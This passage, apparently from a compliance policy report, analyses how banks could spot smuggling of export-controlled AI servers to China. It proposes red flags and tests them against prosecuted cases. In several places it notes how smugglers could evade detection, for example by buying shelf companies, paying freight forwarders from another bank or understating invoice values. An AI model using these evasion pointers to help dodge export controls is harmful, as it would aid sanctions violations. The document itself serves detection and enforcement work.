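| Place where the servers will run | Only if the papers happen to give it | None |
| Onward shipment to China | None | None |

With the invoice and packing list, the Texas bank can work out what the goods are even if the distributor calls them "computer equipment", because ordinary servers do not cost $300,000 or arrive in 170 kg crates. The bank can then ask for the BIS licence and the end-user certification that BIS encourages exporters to collect. The certification should list the ECCNs and the installation address.

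The distributor's bank checks documents and does not inspect the goods, so the papers could be false. The description is easy to change, but the price is harder to falsify because a letter of credit pays the amount on the invoice. If the parties declared the servers at $15,000 each, the credit would pay out $960,000, and the buyer would have to send the other $18.24 million some other way, which would be difficult to explain.

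The $19 million order would fall below two government size thresholds, so an alert that filtered by either one would miss it. In its 2025 chip guidance, BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, the 64 servers would draw roughly 0.65 megawatts before cooling. Their combined TPP of about 8.1 million is also below the 12 million threshold in the November rule on remote access.

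If the bank sees only the wire transfers, it cannot use most of the goods list. The memo field in an international transfer typically holds up to 140 characters, and the sender may write only "PI 88213 DEPOSIT". The $5.76 million could be a deposit on 64 AI servers or full payment for 576 ordinary ones. Smugglers are free to arrange payment this way, since most international trade runs on open account. FinCEN later found that banks reporting suspected Russian evasion often could not tell what had been exported.

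The Texas bank knows that its customer sells servers, and it can ask for the invoice, which would give it most of the missing details. A New York bank that only forwards the payment has no relationship with either company, so it would have to ask another bank and wait for an answer.

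## Writing red flags that a bank can see

A wire transfer seldom names the goods, so most of an alert has to describe suspicious customers and payments. FinCEN and BIS did this for Russia with 22 red flags in the 2022 alert and nine more in the 2023 supplemental alert, by the law firm Thompson Hine's count. Their 2023 global notice lists 13 red flags. Several repeat earlier ones, and none is specific to AI chips.

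### The scheme behind the Russian flags

Many of the flags come from one typology, in which a buyer in Russia sets up or hires a front company to hide who wants the goods. The front company is in a country that has not restricted exports to Russia. It opens an account at a local bank, orders chips from an American or European distributor, and pays in dollars. Few foreign banks can settle dollar payments themselves, so the money usually passes through a US correspondent bank, which holds dollar accounts for foreign banks. The distributor ships the chips to the front company or to a warehouse at a transshipment point, and a freight forwarder sends them on to Russia.

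Each bank that handles the payment sees different information. The front company's bank knows when the company started, who runs it and where its money comes from, but the bank is abroad and usually has no duty to report to FinCEN. The distributor's bank knows the distributor well but knows very little about the front company. The correspondent bank has neither company as a customer, so it can make little use of a red flag about a company's line of business.

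Chip smugglers can copy this route, or they can put the front company in the United States, buy servers as an ordinary domestic customer and export them afterwards. The front company's bank is then American, has the full account records and must file SARs. An alert on chips should aim many of its flags at this bank, which is best placed to notice suspicious activity.

### What the joint red flags detect

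The flags in the three documents fall into seven groups:

| What the flag detects | Typical example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The customer will not say who the end users or owners are | 2023 supplemental alert, 2023 global notice |
| Where it is | A phone number's country code does not match the destination | 2023 global notice |
| How the payment travels | A payment due from a country of concern now comes from another country or company | 2022 alert, 2023 global notice |
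| Whether the goods fit the business | A customer makes large purchases from electronics wholesalers and also pays shipping companies | 2022 alert |
| Price | The customer pays far more than the market price | 2023 supplemental alert, 2023 global notice |
| Timing | A company that started after 24 February 2022, outside the coalition against Russia, pays for dual-use goods | 2023 supplemental alert |
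| Links to listed parties | A company shares an address or an owner with one on the Entity List | 2023 global notice |

Banks can use the payment flags without any trade documents, and these flags should work for chips too. Suppose BIS refuses a distributor a licence to sell H200s to a company in Shanghai. The distributor returns the deposit, and three weeks later the same amount arrives from a new company in Singapore. The distributor's bank can see the deposit, the refund and the new payment, even if it knows nothing about the chips.

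The global notice's flag for open-account payments is much too broad. FinCEN and BIS joined its two conditions, a transshipment point and listed goods, with "and/or". If meeting either one is enough, the flag covers nearly every invoice that a company in Singapore pays.

A bank needs trade documents or some knowledge of the goods to apply at least four of the notice's 13 flags. For instance, it can only notice that a letter of credit is consigned to the issuing bank, with no end user on the invoice, if it handles the documents. It can only judge whether an item fits "the purchaser's line of business" if it knows what the item is. The line-of-business flag has also become weaker for AI servers, because hospitals, insurers and car makers now have plausible reasons to buy them.

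The flags about identity apply unchanged to chips, but some are easy to avoid. The agencies flagged companies with "little to no web presence", which was a sensible sign in 2023, but a smuggler can now have AI build a convincing company website in an afternoon. The flag for refusing to name the owners is harder to avoid, because the smuggler has to invent an answer that the bank can check.

Banks already compare customers' names with the government's lists automatically, so a smuggler uses a name that is not on them. An address shared with a listed company is a better clue. In June 2024, BIS added eight addresses in Hong Kong to the Entity List without naming the companies there. However, company-services firms in Hong Kong often register hundreds of unrelated businesses at one office, so a shared address can easily be a coincidence.

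Four of the nine flags in the 2023 supplemental alert concern timing. The agencies left all four out of the global notice, presumably because evasion on behalf of Iran, China and others has no common starting date. BIS used timing as a red flag again in the 2025 chip guidance.

### The chip guidance, item by item

BIS wrote the chip guidance's eleven red flags and seven due-diligence steps for exporters, who can question the buyer or refuse the order. Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's standing guidance on knowing one's customer, an exporter that notices a red flag must look into it, and it risks a violation if it finds no good explanation and ships anyway. A bank cannot refuse the order and can question only its own customer, but it may file a report while the matter is still unclear.

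BIS may still expect banks to pay attention. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS official chip guidance signals significant increase in compliance expectations* (2025), the trade lawyer Tamer Soliman said BIS was starting to treat the financial sector as its "eyes and ears".

The table below rates each item for a bank that holds the buyer's account. "Visible" means the bank can find the information in its own records or in public sources. "On request" means it would have to ask the customer.

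| Item in the 2025 chip guidance | Rating | What the bank could use |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 1: the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | On request | Purchase history |
| Flag 2: it received some before then, and far more afterwards | Visible | Rising payments to the same suppliers |
| Flag 3: it orders large quantities from a home address | Visible | Address on file |
| Flag 4: it has little online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages | Visible | Web search |
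| Flag 5: the installation address or the parent's headquarters is unknown | On request | Customer's answer, contract |
| Flag 6: the consignee is a business that would not need many AI chips | On request | Shipping papers |
| Flag 7: it shares or nearly shares an address with a listed party | Visible | Address and government lists |
| Flag 8: the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Visible | Address and web search |
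| Flag 9: the purchaser is in a country that needs a licence | Visible | Address on file |
| Flag 10: the data centre cannot confirm its power, cooling and space | Seller only | |
| Flag 11: a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | On request | Customer's answer, compared with incoming payments |
| Step 1: check when the company started | Visible | Company registry |
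| Step 2: check for a parent in China or another embargoed country | Visible | Ownership records |
| Step 3: check that the goods fit the end user's business | Visible | Line of business on file |
| Step 4: tell customers about the licence rules | Seller only | |
| Step 5: obtain an end-user certification | On request | Copy of the certification |
| Step 6: obtain a written statement from the data centre, and ideally visit it | On request | Copy of the statement |
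| Step 7: check whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers | Seller only | |

That makes nine items visible to the bank. The bank could ask about six of them, but only the seller can deal with the other three. Some of these ratings overstate what the bank can see. For example, it can see that payments to a server maker have risen, but not whether the customer bought accelerators or laptops.

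Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* divides the red flags into two groups. Chip companies already knew the first group, which includes shell-company addresses, from the Russia and Iran guidance. BIS tailored the second group to AI chips, and it includes odd purchases since 2022 and missing AI infrastructure. Banks can see most of the familiar flags but far fewer of the tailored ones, so a drafter cannot simply copy the chip guidance into an alert for banks.

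The distributor's bank can see less about the buyer. It can look up the buyer's address, website and founding date, but it must ask the distributor about the buyer's owners, business and plans. A correspondent bank could run the same searches on the names in a payment, but it handles far too many payments to do this often.

The distributor may already have the answers, however. Besides the end-user certification, BIS suggests that exporters collect the buyer's business licence, the location of its ultimate parent's headquarters and, if the buyer will resell the goods, the name of the next customer. An alert could tell banks that careful distributors keep these records and that banks should ask for them when a large foreign order looks odd. BIS only recommends these steps, so a distributor without the records has broken no rule, but a bank would reasonably wonder why a company selling $19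 million of servers never asked where they were going.

### The date test

Under the Russian timing flags, a company outside the coalition is suspect if it started after the invasion on 24 February 2022 and trades in sensitive goods. An older importer is suspect if, after that date, it bought goods of the nine priority types for the first time or sharply increased its purchases of them.

The invasion made this a good test because most lawful trade in chips with Russia stopped within weeks, while demand in neighbouring countries had no obvious reason to jump. A new company in Kyrgyzstan that imported large numbers of processors in the summer of 2022 therefore needed an explanation. Some explanations were innocent, since many Russians moved to Armenia, Georgia and Central Asia that year and started businesses there. But a software firm run by emigrants needs laptops and has little use for loose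 capacitors in bulk.

For chips, BIS used October 2022, the month of the first controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, and demand for accelerators rose worldwide. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $3.8 billion in the quarter that ended that October. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, the figure was $107.6 billion, about 28 times as much and up 110% from a year earlier. A lawful customer whose purchases merely kept pace with the market would have met the flag for a "significant increase" many times over.

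Flags 1 and 2 of the chip guidance also cover nearly all customers. Before October 2022, only a handful of products, chiefly Nvidia's A100, would have counted as advanced chips under the new thresholds. Any company that had not bought them by then meets flag 1, and almost every other company has since bought more and so meets flag 2. Only a customer whose purchases have stayed roughly flat since 2022 avoids both. BIS also applies flag 1 to domestic customers, who may never have received an "export", so on a literal reading the flag covers nearly every buyer in the United States.

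Nvidia's sales have grown fastest outside the few giant cloud companies. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts sales to AI cloud firms, industrial companies and other enterprises at $47.5 billion for the quarter, up 195% in a year. Sales to the giants were $60.1 billion, up about 71% by subtraction. Many of the buyers in the faster-growing group are new. Mistral, the French AI developer, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both started in 2023. In Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described more AI start-ups "across more industries, and in more countries". Huang has an interest in promoting his market, but the sales figures support him.

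A flag is useful to the extent that smugglers match it more often than lawful buyers do. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten front companies started after the chosen date. If one in ten lawful importers did too, as might have been true for Russia, the flag multiplies a company's odds of being a front by nine. If six in ten lawful buyers of AI servers did, it multiplies the odds by 1.5. The flag would be weak for chips under any plausible figures, so it should not be enough on its own to start a review.

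The flag also gets weaker every year. A company that started in November 2022 is now four years old and may have staff, audited accounts and a long record with its bank. A smuggler who knows about the test can pass it immediately by buying a shelf company, an old business that someone registered and left unused for later sale.

Several changes would make it sharper:

- **Age at the time of purchase.** A company that spends $5 million on servers three months after it starts is odder than one that does so after three years, whatever the calendar date. This version of the flag doesn't go stale.
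- **Source of the money.** A real start-up usually has investors, whose money reaches its account well before the hardware order and whom it can name. A front company's money tends to come from whoever wants the servers, shortly before it pays for them.
- **Growth compared with the market.** When Nvidia's data-centre sales double in a year, a customer that doubles its purchases tells the bank nothing. A tenfold rise is more interesting, although new companies often start from zero.
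- **A link to a listed company.** In Supplement No. 3, BIS treats it as a red flag if a new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, especially if the seller used to supply the listed company with similar goods. It also flags a new customer that asks for something designed for a company that is now on the list.

The last change is probably the most valuable. Suppose BIS lists a server company in March, and in May its former finance director opens an account for a new firm, which starts paying the same distributor. The AI boom explains why new firms appear, but not why this one has the same people and supplier as the listed company. The bank knows the director's name from the account opening and can see who receives the payments. To make the connection, it also needs the names of the listed company's managers, which the Entity List usually omits but an alert could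 supply.

Later rule changes offer better dates than October 2022. One is 19 November 2026, when BIS extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. If new companies in a nearby country without that requirement suddenly order thousands of accelerators in early 2027, the general growth of AI would not explain the timing well. The flag would still catch some lawful buyers, who may also move there to avoid the paperwork. It would also become much less useful within about a year, once the new pattern of trade had settled.

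### Transshipment points and allied states

In the 2022 alert, FinCEN and BIS named 18 common transshipment points for goods bound for Russia and Belarus: Armenia, Brazil, China, Georgia, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mexico, Nicaragua, Serbia, Singapore, South Africa, Taiwan, Tajikistan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan.

The list is a poor fit for AI chips. It treats China as a transshipment point, but China is the main forbidden destination for them. Of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026, the list of 18 includes Brazil and Singapore but omits Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese buyers had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan. Of those three,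 only Taiwan is on the list. Several other listed countries, such as Tajikistan and Nicaragua, were plausible detours for goods bound for Russia but would be strange places for a large AI data centre, so an order from there would stand out even without the list.

A new list would have a different problem, because the likely transshipment points for chips are also important to the lawful trade. Taiwanese companies build a large share of the world's AI servers, and Malaysia has many real data centres. Multinational companies often pay their bills through Singapore. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. A bank that flagged every payment from Singapore for goods delivered elsewhere would mostly flag Nvidia's normal business.

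WorldECR reports that Singapore's government warned companies in April 2025 not to use the country to evade other states' controls on chips. A country can be a common route for smugglers and still be willing to help catch them, which is one reason to be careful about naming it in a public alert.

The Russian flags also distinguish between allied states and others, on the reasonable assumption that a company in Germany faces German controls on exports to Russia. The distinction was imperfect, since Taiwan belonged to the coalition but was also on the list of transshipment points.

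For chips, the buyer's country often matters less than its parent company's. Under the headquarters test that BIS confirmed in May 2026, a sale to a Chinese-owned firm in Munich needs a licence, while a sale to a German firm next door generally doesn't. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners wherever the customer operates. If an alert told banks to worry less about buyers in allied countries, they would overlook these Chinese-owned firms.

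Banks can only partly trace who owns a corporate customer. They normally record the individuals who own at least a quarter of it, along with someone who controls it. Those records may not show where the customer's parent is headquartered. If the customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders, there may be no individual who owns a quarter. Banks also have less official information to check a customer's answer against, because FinCEN ended its ownership-reporting requirement for US companies in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. An alert should therefore request that banks ask companies that buy AI servers where their ultimate parent is headquartered.

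A short, dated country list could still help if banks used it only when they also saw a mismatch. For example, a Malaysian address means little by itself, but it means more if the company has no premises there, a company in Hong Kong pays its bills and the servers are going to a freight warehouse. BIS could keep the list in the same web annex as the licence rules and update it as routes change.

### Twelve red flags for AI servers

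The flags below use information that at least one bank in a deal would have or could ask for. FinCEN and BIS have not issued any of the flags marked "Proposal". Flags marked "adapted" are based on ideas that the agencies published in a form better suited to Russia or exporters than to banks and AI chips. The dollar amounts and time limits are also suggestions.

| Red flag | Source | Data needed | Commonest innocent explanation |
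|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company less than a year old pays over $1 million to a server maker or distributor | Adapted from 2025 chip guidance | Starting date, payee's name | A start-up is spending its investors' money |
| 2. An unrelated company pays the distributor for the buyer, or sends the buyer nearly the full price a few days earlier | Proposal | Incoming and outgoing payments | The buyer is a reseller whose customer paid in advance |
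| 3. The buyer says it will run the servers itself but pays nobody for electricity or data-centre space | Adapted from 2025 chip guidance | Several months of payments | Another company in the group pays |
| 4. The buyer's business has no apparent use for AI servers | 2023 global notice, 2025 chip guidance | Line of business, invoice | The company is moving into AI, as some cryptocurrency miners have |
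| 5. The buyer's address is a home, virtual office, law office or shipping company | 2025 chip guidance | Address, web search | A small firm uses its lawyer's address |
| 6. The buyer shares an address, owner or senior manager with a listed company | 2023 global notice, Supplement No. 3 | Owners, managers, government lists | They share an office building, or two people share a name |
| 7. The buyer will not say where the servers will run or where its ultimate parent is | 2023 supplemental alert, 2025 chip guidance | Answer to the bank's question | A contract requires secrecy |
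| 8. A distributor has no end-user certification for a large foreign order | Proposal | Distributor's customer file | A small distributor did not know that BIS recommends one |
| 9. A buyer that says it will use the servers at home pays an international freight forwarder soon after buying them | Adapted from 2022 alert | Payees' names and dates | It exports other goods, or is returning faulty servers |
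| 10. One foreign account pays several server distributors in smaller amounts | Adapted from 2023 supplemental alert | Payments to different distributors | No single distributor had enough stock |
| 11. New companies in one country place large orders soon after BIS tightens the rules for its neighbours | Proposal | Starting dates, payment history, date of the rule | Lawful buyers want to avoid licence delays |
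| 12. An intermediary pays a foreign data centre over $1 million a month and receives similar sums from Chinese companies | Proposal | Incoming and outgoing payments | It resells computing power lawfully, within the licence rules |

Flags 2 and 9 are probably the strongest because they follow the steps of the smuggling. A front company needs someone else's money, and somebody has to send the servers on. Flag 9 works best when the front company is in the United States and uses one bank for everything. A careful smuggler would avoid it by paying the forwarder from a different bank or having the real buyer pay the forwarder abroad.

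A payment from China should not count as a red flag by itself, since a sale to China can be lawful with a licence. Under flag 2, a payment from a Shanghai company is suspicious if the named buyer is an unrelated firm in Malaysia. If the Shanghai company is the named buyer, the bank can ask for the licence.

The table deliberately leaves out two of the agencies' older flags. One is a customer who overpays. Lawful buyers also pay extra for accelerators when supplies run short, and Huang said in November 2025 that Nvidia's chips for cloud providers were "sold out". The other, from BIS, is a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. Banks can easily see whether a purchase involves a loan, but a distributor may well demand full payment in advance from a new customer, and a start-up may have just raised the money.

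BIS also flags buyers who decline routine installation, training or maintenance. This is a useful sign of diversion, since a smuggler does not want the manufacturer's engineers to visit. But a bank could detect it only by noticing that a payment for support is missing, and sellers often include support in the price of the server. This red flag should therefore stay in the guidance for exporters and be left out of the guidance for banks.

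Every flag in the table has an innocent explanation, so the flags are most useful in combination. Suppose the Malaysian company's order for 64 servers is paid for by wire transfer, and the bank in Texas sees that the $5.76 million deposit comes from an unrelated company in Hong Kong. A registry search shows that the Malaysian buyer is five months old. The bank asks the distributor for the end-user certification, and the installation address on it is a freight company's warehouse. The buyer might have a Hong Kong investor and a data centre that isn't ready yet. Still, the bank now has three reasons for suspicion from one wire record, one registry search and one question to the distributor.

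## Testing the red flags on prosecuted chip cases

The Malaysian company with 64 servers is fictional, but prosecutors have described enough real buyers to test the red flags. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 17 November, counts 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. The six American cases below also have 17 defendants if Hao Global and its owner are counted separately, so they are probably the same six. The seventh case is from Singapore.

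| Case | Alleged goods | Payments on record | Declared business | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips | From companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024 | Not stated | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers stopped | Over $3.89 million from China | Real estate | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
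| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s | Over $50 million from China | Not stated | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner, October 2025; charges against two others |
| Thai orders, Georgia | $170 million order, not completed | Over $20 million from an Atlanta man, January 2024 | Not stated | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million of it diverted | Through New York banks; origin not stated | Not stated | One guilty plea, November 2026; one defendant pleading not guilty, one at large |
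| Earthmade Computer, California | Over $300 million in servers | Over $176 million from two Malaysian companies, January to October 2024 | Server reseller | Charges against the owner, September 2026 |
| Aperia Group, Singapore | Servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Alleged proceeds in executives' accounts and a house | IT and cloud services, to judge by its companies' names | Charges against four people and four companies, July 2026 |

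The guilty pleas are admissions, but everything else is allegation, and one defendant's plea does not prove the case against the others. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not identify the case that ruling came from. Courts may therefore have convicted or cleared some of the people charged in 2025.

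### Small companies with money from China

ALX Solutions, of El Monte, California, most closely matches the company that the flags describe. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), the company started shortly after BIS introduced the first chip controls in October 2022. Investigators found at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies had paid ALX, and the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China. The chips included Nvidia's H100, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

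ALX's bank had about half of this information. It knew how old the company was and could see who was paying it. But investigators used export records, which banks do not receive, to learn where the chips went. Without the destination, a $1 million payment from China to a California hardware exporter looks like ordinary trade. The bank could have asked for the shipping papers behind the payment. Those would have given it reason to question why a Chinese company was paying for goods addressed to a freight company in another country.

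Janford Realtor, of Tampa, had a more obvious mismatch. The company never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that two defendants owned it and used it as a front to buy accelerators, which the group exported through Malaysia and Thailand. Another defendant's Alabama electronics company supplied the accelerators.

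The realtor's name may have made the incoming money look less suspicious, because people in China do buy houses in Florida. The outgoing payments would have looked much more suspicious if Janford paid for accelerators from the same account, because its bank could have seen a realtor sending large sums to an electronics company. The bank may not have seen every purchase, though. Fortune (2025) reports that the group also placed orders through a second, unnamed American company.

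The Florida prosecutors also brought money-laundering charges, including nine counts against one defendant. Under US law, sending money into the country to promote certain crimes can count as laundering even if the money is clean. A bank that receives such a wire may therefore be handling part of the alleged crime, although it cannot tell this from the wire alone.

The Hao Global case is the best established of the three because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted to smuggling. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* places the exports and attempted exports between October 2024 and May 2025. If the $50 million in wires arrived over the same eight months, the company received about $6 million a month. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) calls Hao Global a shell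 company, and a shell company with that much income should stand out in any bank's monitoring.

The wires cover only about a third of the value of the goods. Some of the exports failed, and the buyers may not have paid for those. For example, Commerce agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The Justice Department also says only that the wires "originated" in China. If the money passed through an account in another country first, Hao Global's bank may have seen that country on the payment instead.

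In all three cases, investigators traced money to China. For Russia, FinCEN and BIS told banks to look for nearly the opposite, a payment due from Russia that suddenly came from somewhere else. Chinese companies can usually pay American suppliers in dollars easily, so a chip smuggler has less reason to hide where the money comes from. That also makes money from China a weaker red flag, since thousands of lawful exporters receive it every week.

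In the Thai case, the large payment came from an Atlanta man. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes his October 2023 order for 750 servers from a California hardware company, supposedly for a company in Thailand. He signed a certification that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he transferred over $20 million as part payment. The seller then noticed that a partner in the deal had a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through.

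This fits the flag for an unrelated company that pays on the buyer's behalf, at least if the money came from the man's own account or his company's. The seller's bank would have needed to see the order to notice the mismatch, while his own bank only had to ask what the $20 million was for.

A SAR filed within the usual 30 days would have reached FinCEN around February 2024, when the chip maker was already asking questions. It might have been more useful in April 2024, when, according to prosecutors, the same man tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company. That deal also failed. The seller would have seen a new customer, but the earlier SAR would have contained the man's name.

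### A reseller with the right business

Earthmade Computer is the newest American case and a harder test of the red flags. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that the company's owner, Greg Lui, sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology. Prosecutors say the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, where exporters could send them without a licence at the time.

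Earthmade sold servers as its regular business. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the company's website offers a wide range of servers, along with Nvidia products. The company would therefore not have triggered the line-of-business flag. Its payments also appear consistent with its paperwork, since it shipped to Malaysia and received money from Malaysia.

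The two payers may have been unusual, depending on what business they were in. Kovar calls them shipping companies, but MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) says only that they were involved in the shipments. Customers normally pay shipping companies to move goods, so a shipping company that pays $176 million for servers would need a good explanation. If the payers were ordinary computer traders, the bank would have had little reason for suspicion except the amount, about $17.6 million a month.

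The amount might still have justified a question. When Kovar called Earthmade, he reached a recording of a man who gave only the name Greg. This suggests a small company, though it doesn't show how many people worked there two years earlier. A bank can judge a company's size better than a journalist can, because it often sees the company's payroll and rent. A reseller with very few employees can lawfully handle large orders, since the manufacturer does most of the work, but sales far beyond what its staff could plausibly manage are worth asking about.

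Trade documents for one order would have let a bank financing the shipment recognise the goods without any technical knowledge. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and the packing list showed that they contained export-controlled GPUs. The servers cost about $281,000 each, far above the $100,000 price floor suggested earlier for complete servers. But the bank would have had no evidence that they were going on to China, because the documents gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination.

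### Buyers too large to look odd

The Super Micro case involves more money than all the other American cases combined. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of them to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. One defendant, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

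*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment. Some of the payments went through American banks in New York. Those banks probably saw a large foreign technology buyer repeatedly paying a well-known server maker. Nothing about the payer, the payee or the amounts looks out of place in the way that a realtor dealing in accelerators does.

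The buyer's own bank could have looked for missing payments for electricity or data-centre services. At the earlier round assumptions of $300,000 and 10 kilowatts per server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which draw some 83 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $6 million a month, before cooling. A company actually running the servers would have paid that bill itself or paid a data centre that did.

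Prosecutors allege that the defendants helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data-centre space. If so, the payments under those leases were probably missing or much too small. The buyer could have explained this by saying that the servers were still in storage, and it did rent warehouses. However, AI hardware loses value quickly, so a company that leaves billions of dollars' worth of it in boxes for months should worry its bank for commercial reasons alone.

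This flag may be the only one of the twelve that could have caught the largest case. But the bank best placed to use it was probably outside the United States, with no duty to report to FinCEN, and the New York banks that relayed the dollar payments could not see the buyer's electricity bills.

The manufacturer noticed the growth before any bank is publicly known to have done so. As the buyer's orders increased, the compliance team held shipments and started audits, but prosecutors say insiders got the holds lifted and deceived the auditors. One of the three defendants, the broker Willy Sun, agreed to plead guilty on 12 November 2026 and to give evidence if prosecutors ask him to. EconoTimes reports that two accounts at Taishin Bank are frozen and that Liaw is due in court in May 2027.

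The Singapore case also involves companies with a plausible use for servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the servers' end user. The servers went on to Malaysia, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case* reports that Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges against him and that the group denies the allegations.

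The financial details the police have published concern the profits. They allege that Wei received S$5.8 million in his personal accounts, including about S$3.2 million in criminal proceeds, and that about S$38 million in proceeds went into a house worth S$55 million. Banks can see an executive receive large sums and buy expensive property, but the head of a successful computer company could lawfully do both during an AI boom. These transactions also happen after the sale, when the servers may already be gone, so they are more useful for recovering money than for stopping a shipment.

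A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly controlled a company, Luxuriate Your Life, which told Super Micro that it would hold servers and lease them out. Prosecutors also accuse him of helping someone access another company's bank account without authority. A bank can monitor its own accounts directly, so an unexplained user may be a better red flag than anything on the company's website.

The charges in Singapore are for defrauding the suppliers and laundering money, not for breaking American export rules. A bank in a country without its own chip controls may therefore have a local crime to suspect if a customer lied to the manufacturer to get the servers. The courts have yet to rule on the charges. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China.

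Megaspeed, another Singaporean company, remains under investigation, and the Justice Department had announced no charges against it by 17 November. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring for chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

### The cases against the flags

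The grid uses the six flags for which the public record gives some evidence. "Yes" means the published facts meet the flag. "Partly" means they fit but lack an important detail, such as a date or the owner of an account. "No" means they contradict the flag. A dash means the facts do not settle the matter or the flag does not apply.

| Case | New company, large purchase (flag 1) | Someone else's money (flag 2) | No data-centre bills (flag 3) | Business does not fit (flag 4) | No end-user certification (flag 8) | Pays a freight forwarder (flag 9) |
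|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |
| Janford Realtor | – | Partly | – | Yes | – | – |
| Hao Global | – | Partly | – | Partly | – | – |
| Thai orders | – | Partly | – | – | No | – |
| Earthmade Computer | – | Partly | – | No | No | – |
| Super Micro servers | – | – | Partly | – | No | – |
| Aperia Group | – | – | – | No | No | – |

Only one of the 42 cells is a clear "yes", and well over half are dashes. Prosecutors write their announcements to explain a crime, and they rarely mention when a company opened its account or whether it paid for electricity. Many dashes therefore don't show that a flag is useless.

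The red flag for handling someone else's money does best, with a partial match in five cases. The match is weaker for Earthmade, a reseller, because the money may have looked like customers paying for their orders. It is stronger for Hao Global and Janford, because the bank could have asked why companies with no visible hardware business were receiving millions from China.

The flag for a missing end-user certification performs worst. In all four cases with relevant facts, the suppliers had received some assurance about the end user or destination, and it was allegedly false. A bank that checked only that a certification existed would have been wrongly reassured. The flag should instead cover a certification that conflicts with the bank's other information, such as one naming a Thai user for servers that an unrelated American is paying for.

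ALX also suggests a flag missing from the list of twelve: **a small hardware exporter ships to one country but is paid by companies in another.** To spot this, the bank would need the exporter's shipping papers, or at least the name of the customer on the invoice. The most common innocent explanation is that a multinational pays its bills centrally, as many of Nvidia's customers do through Singapore. This is much less plausible for a small exporter whose only consignees are freight companies.

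No case clearly tests the other six flags. The published facts include no company on the Entity List that shares an address or manager with the buyer, and no single foreign account that pays several distributors. The flags about rented computing and sudden orders after a rule change mostly concern events since November 2026, which is too recent for a prosecution. The flags about buyers' addresses and refusals to answer questions depend on details that the announcements leave out.

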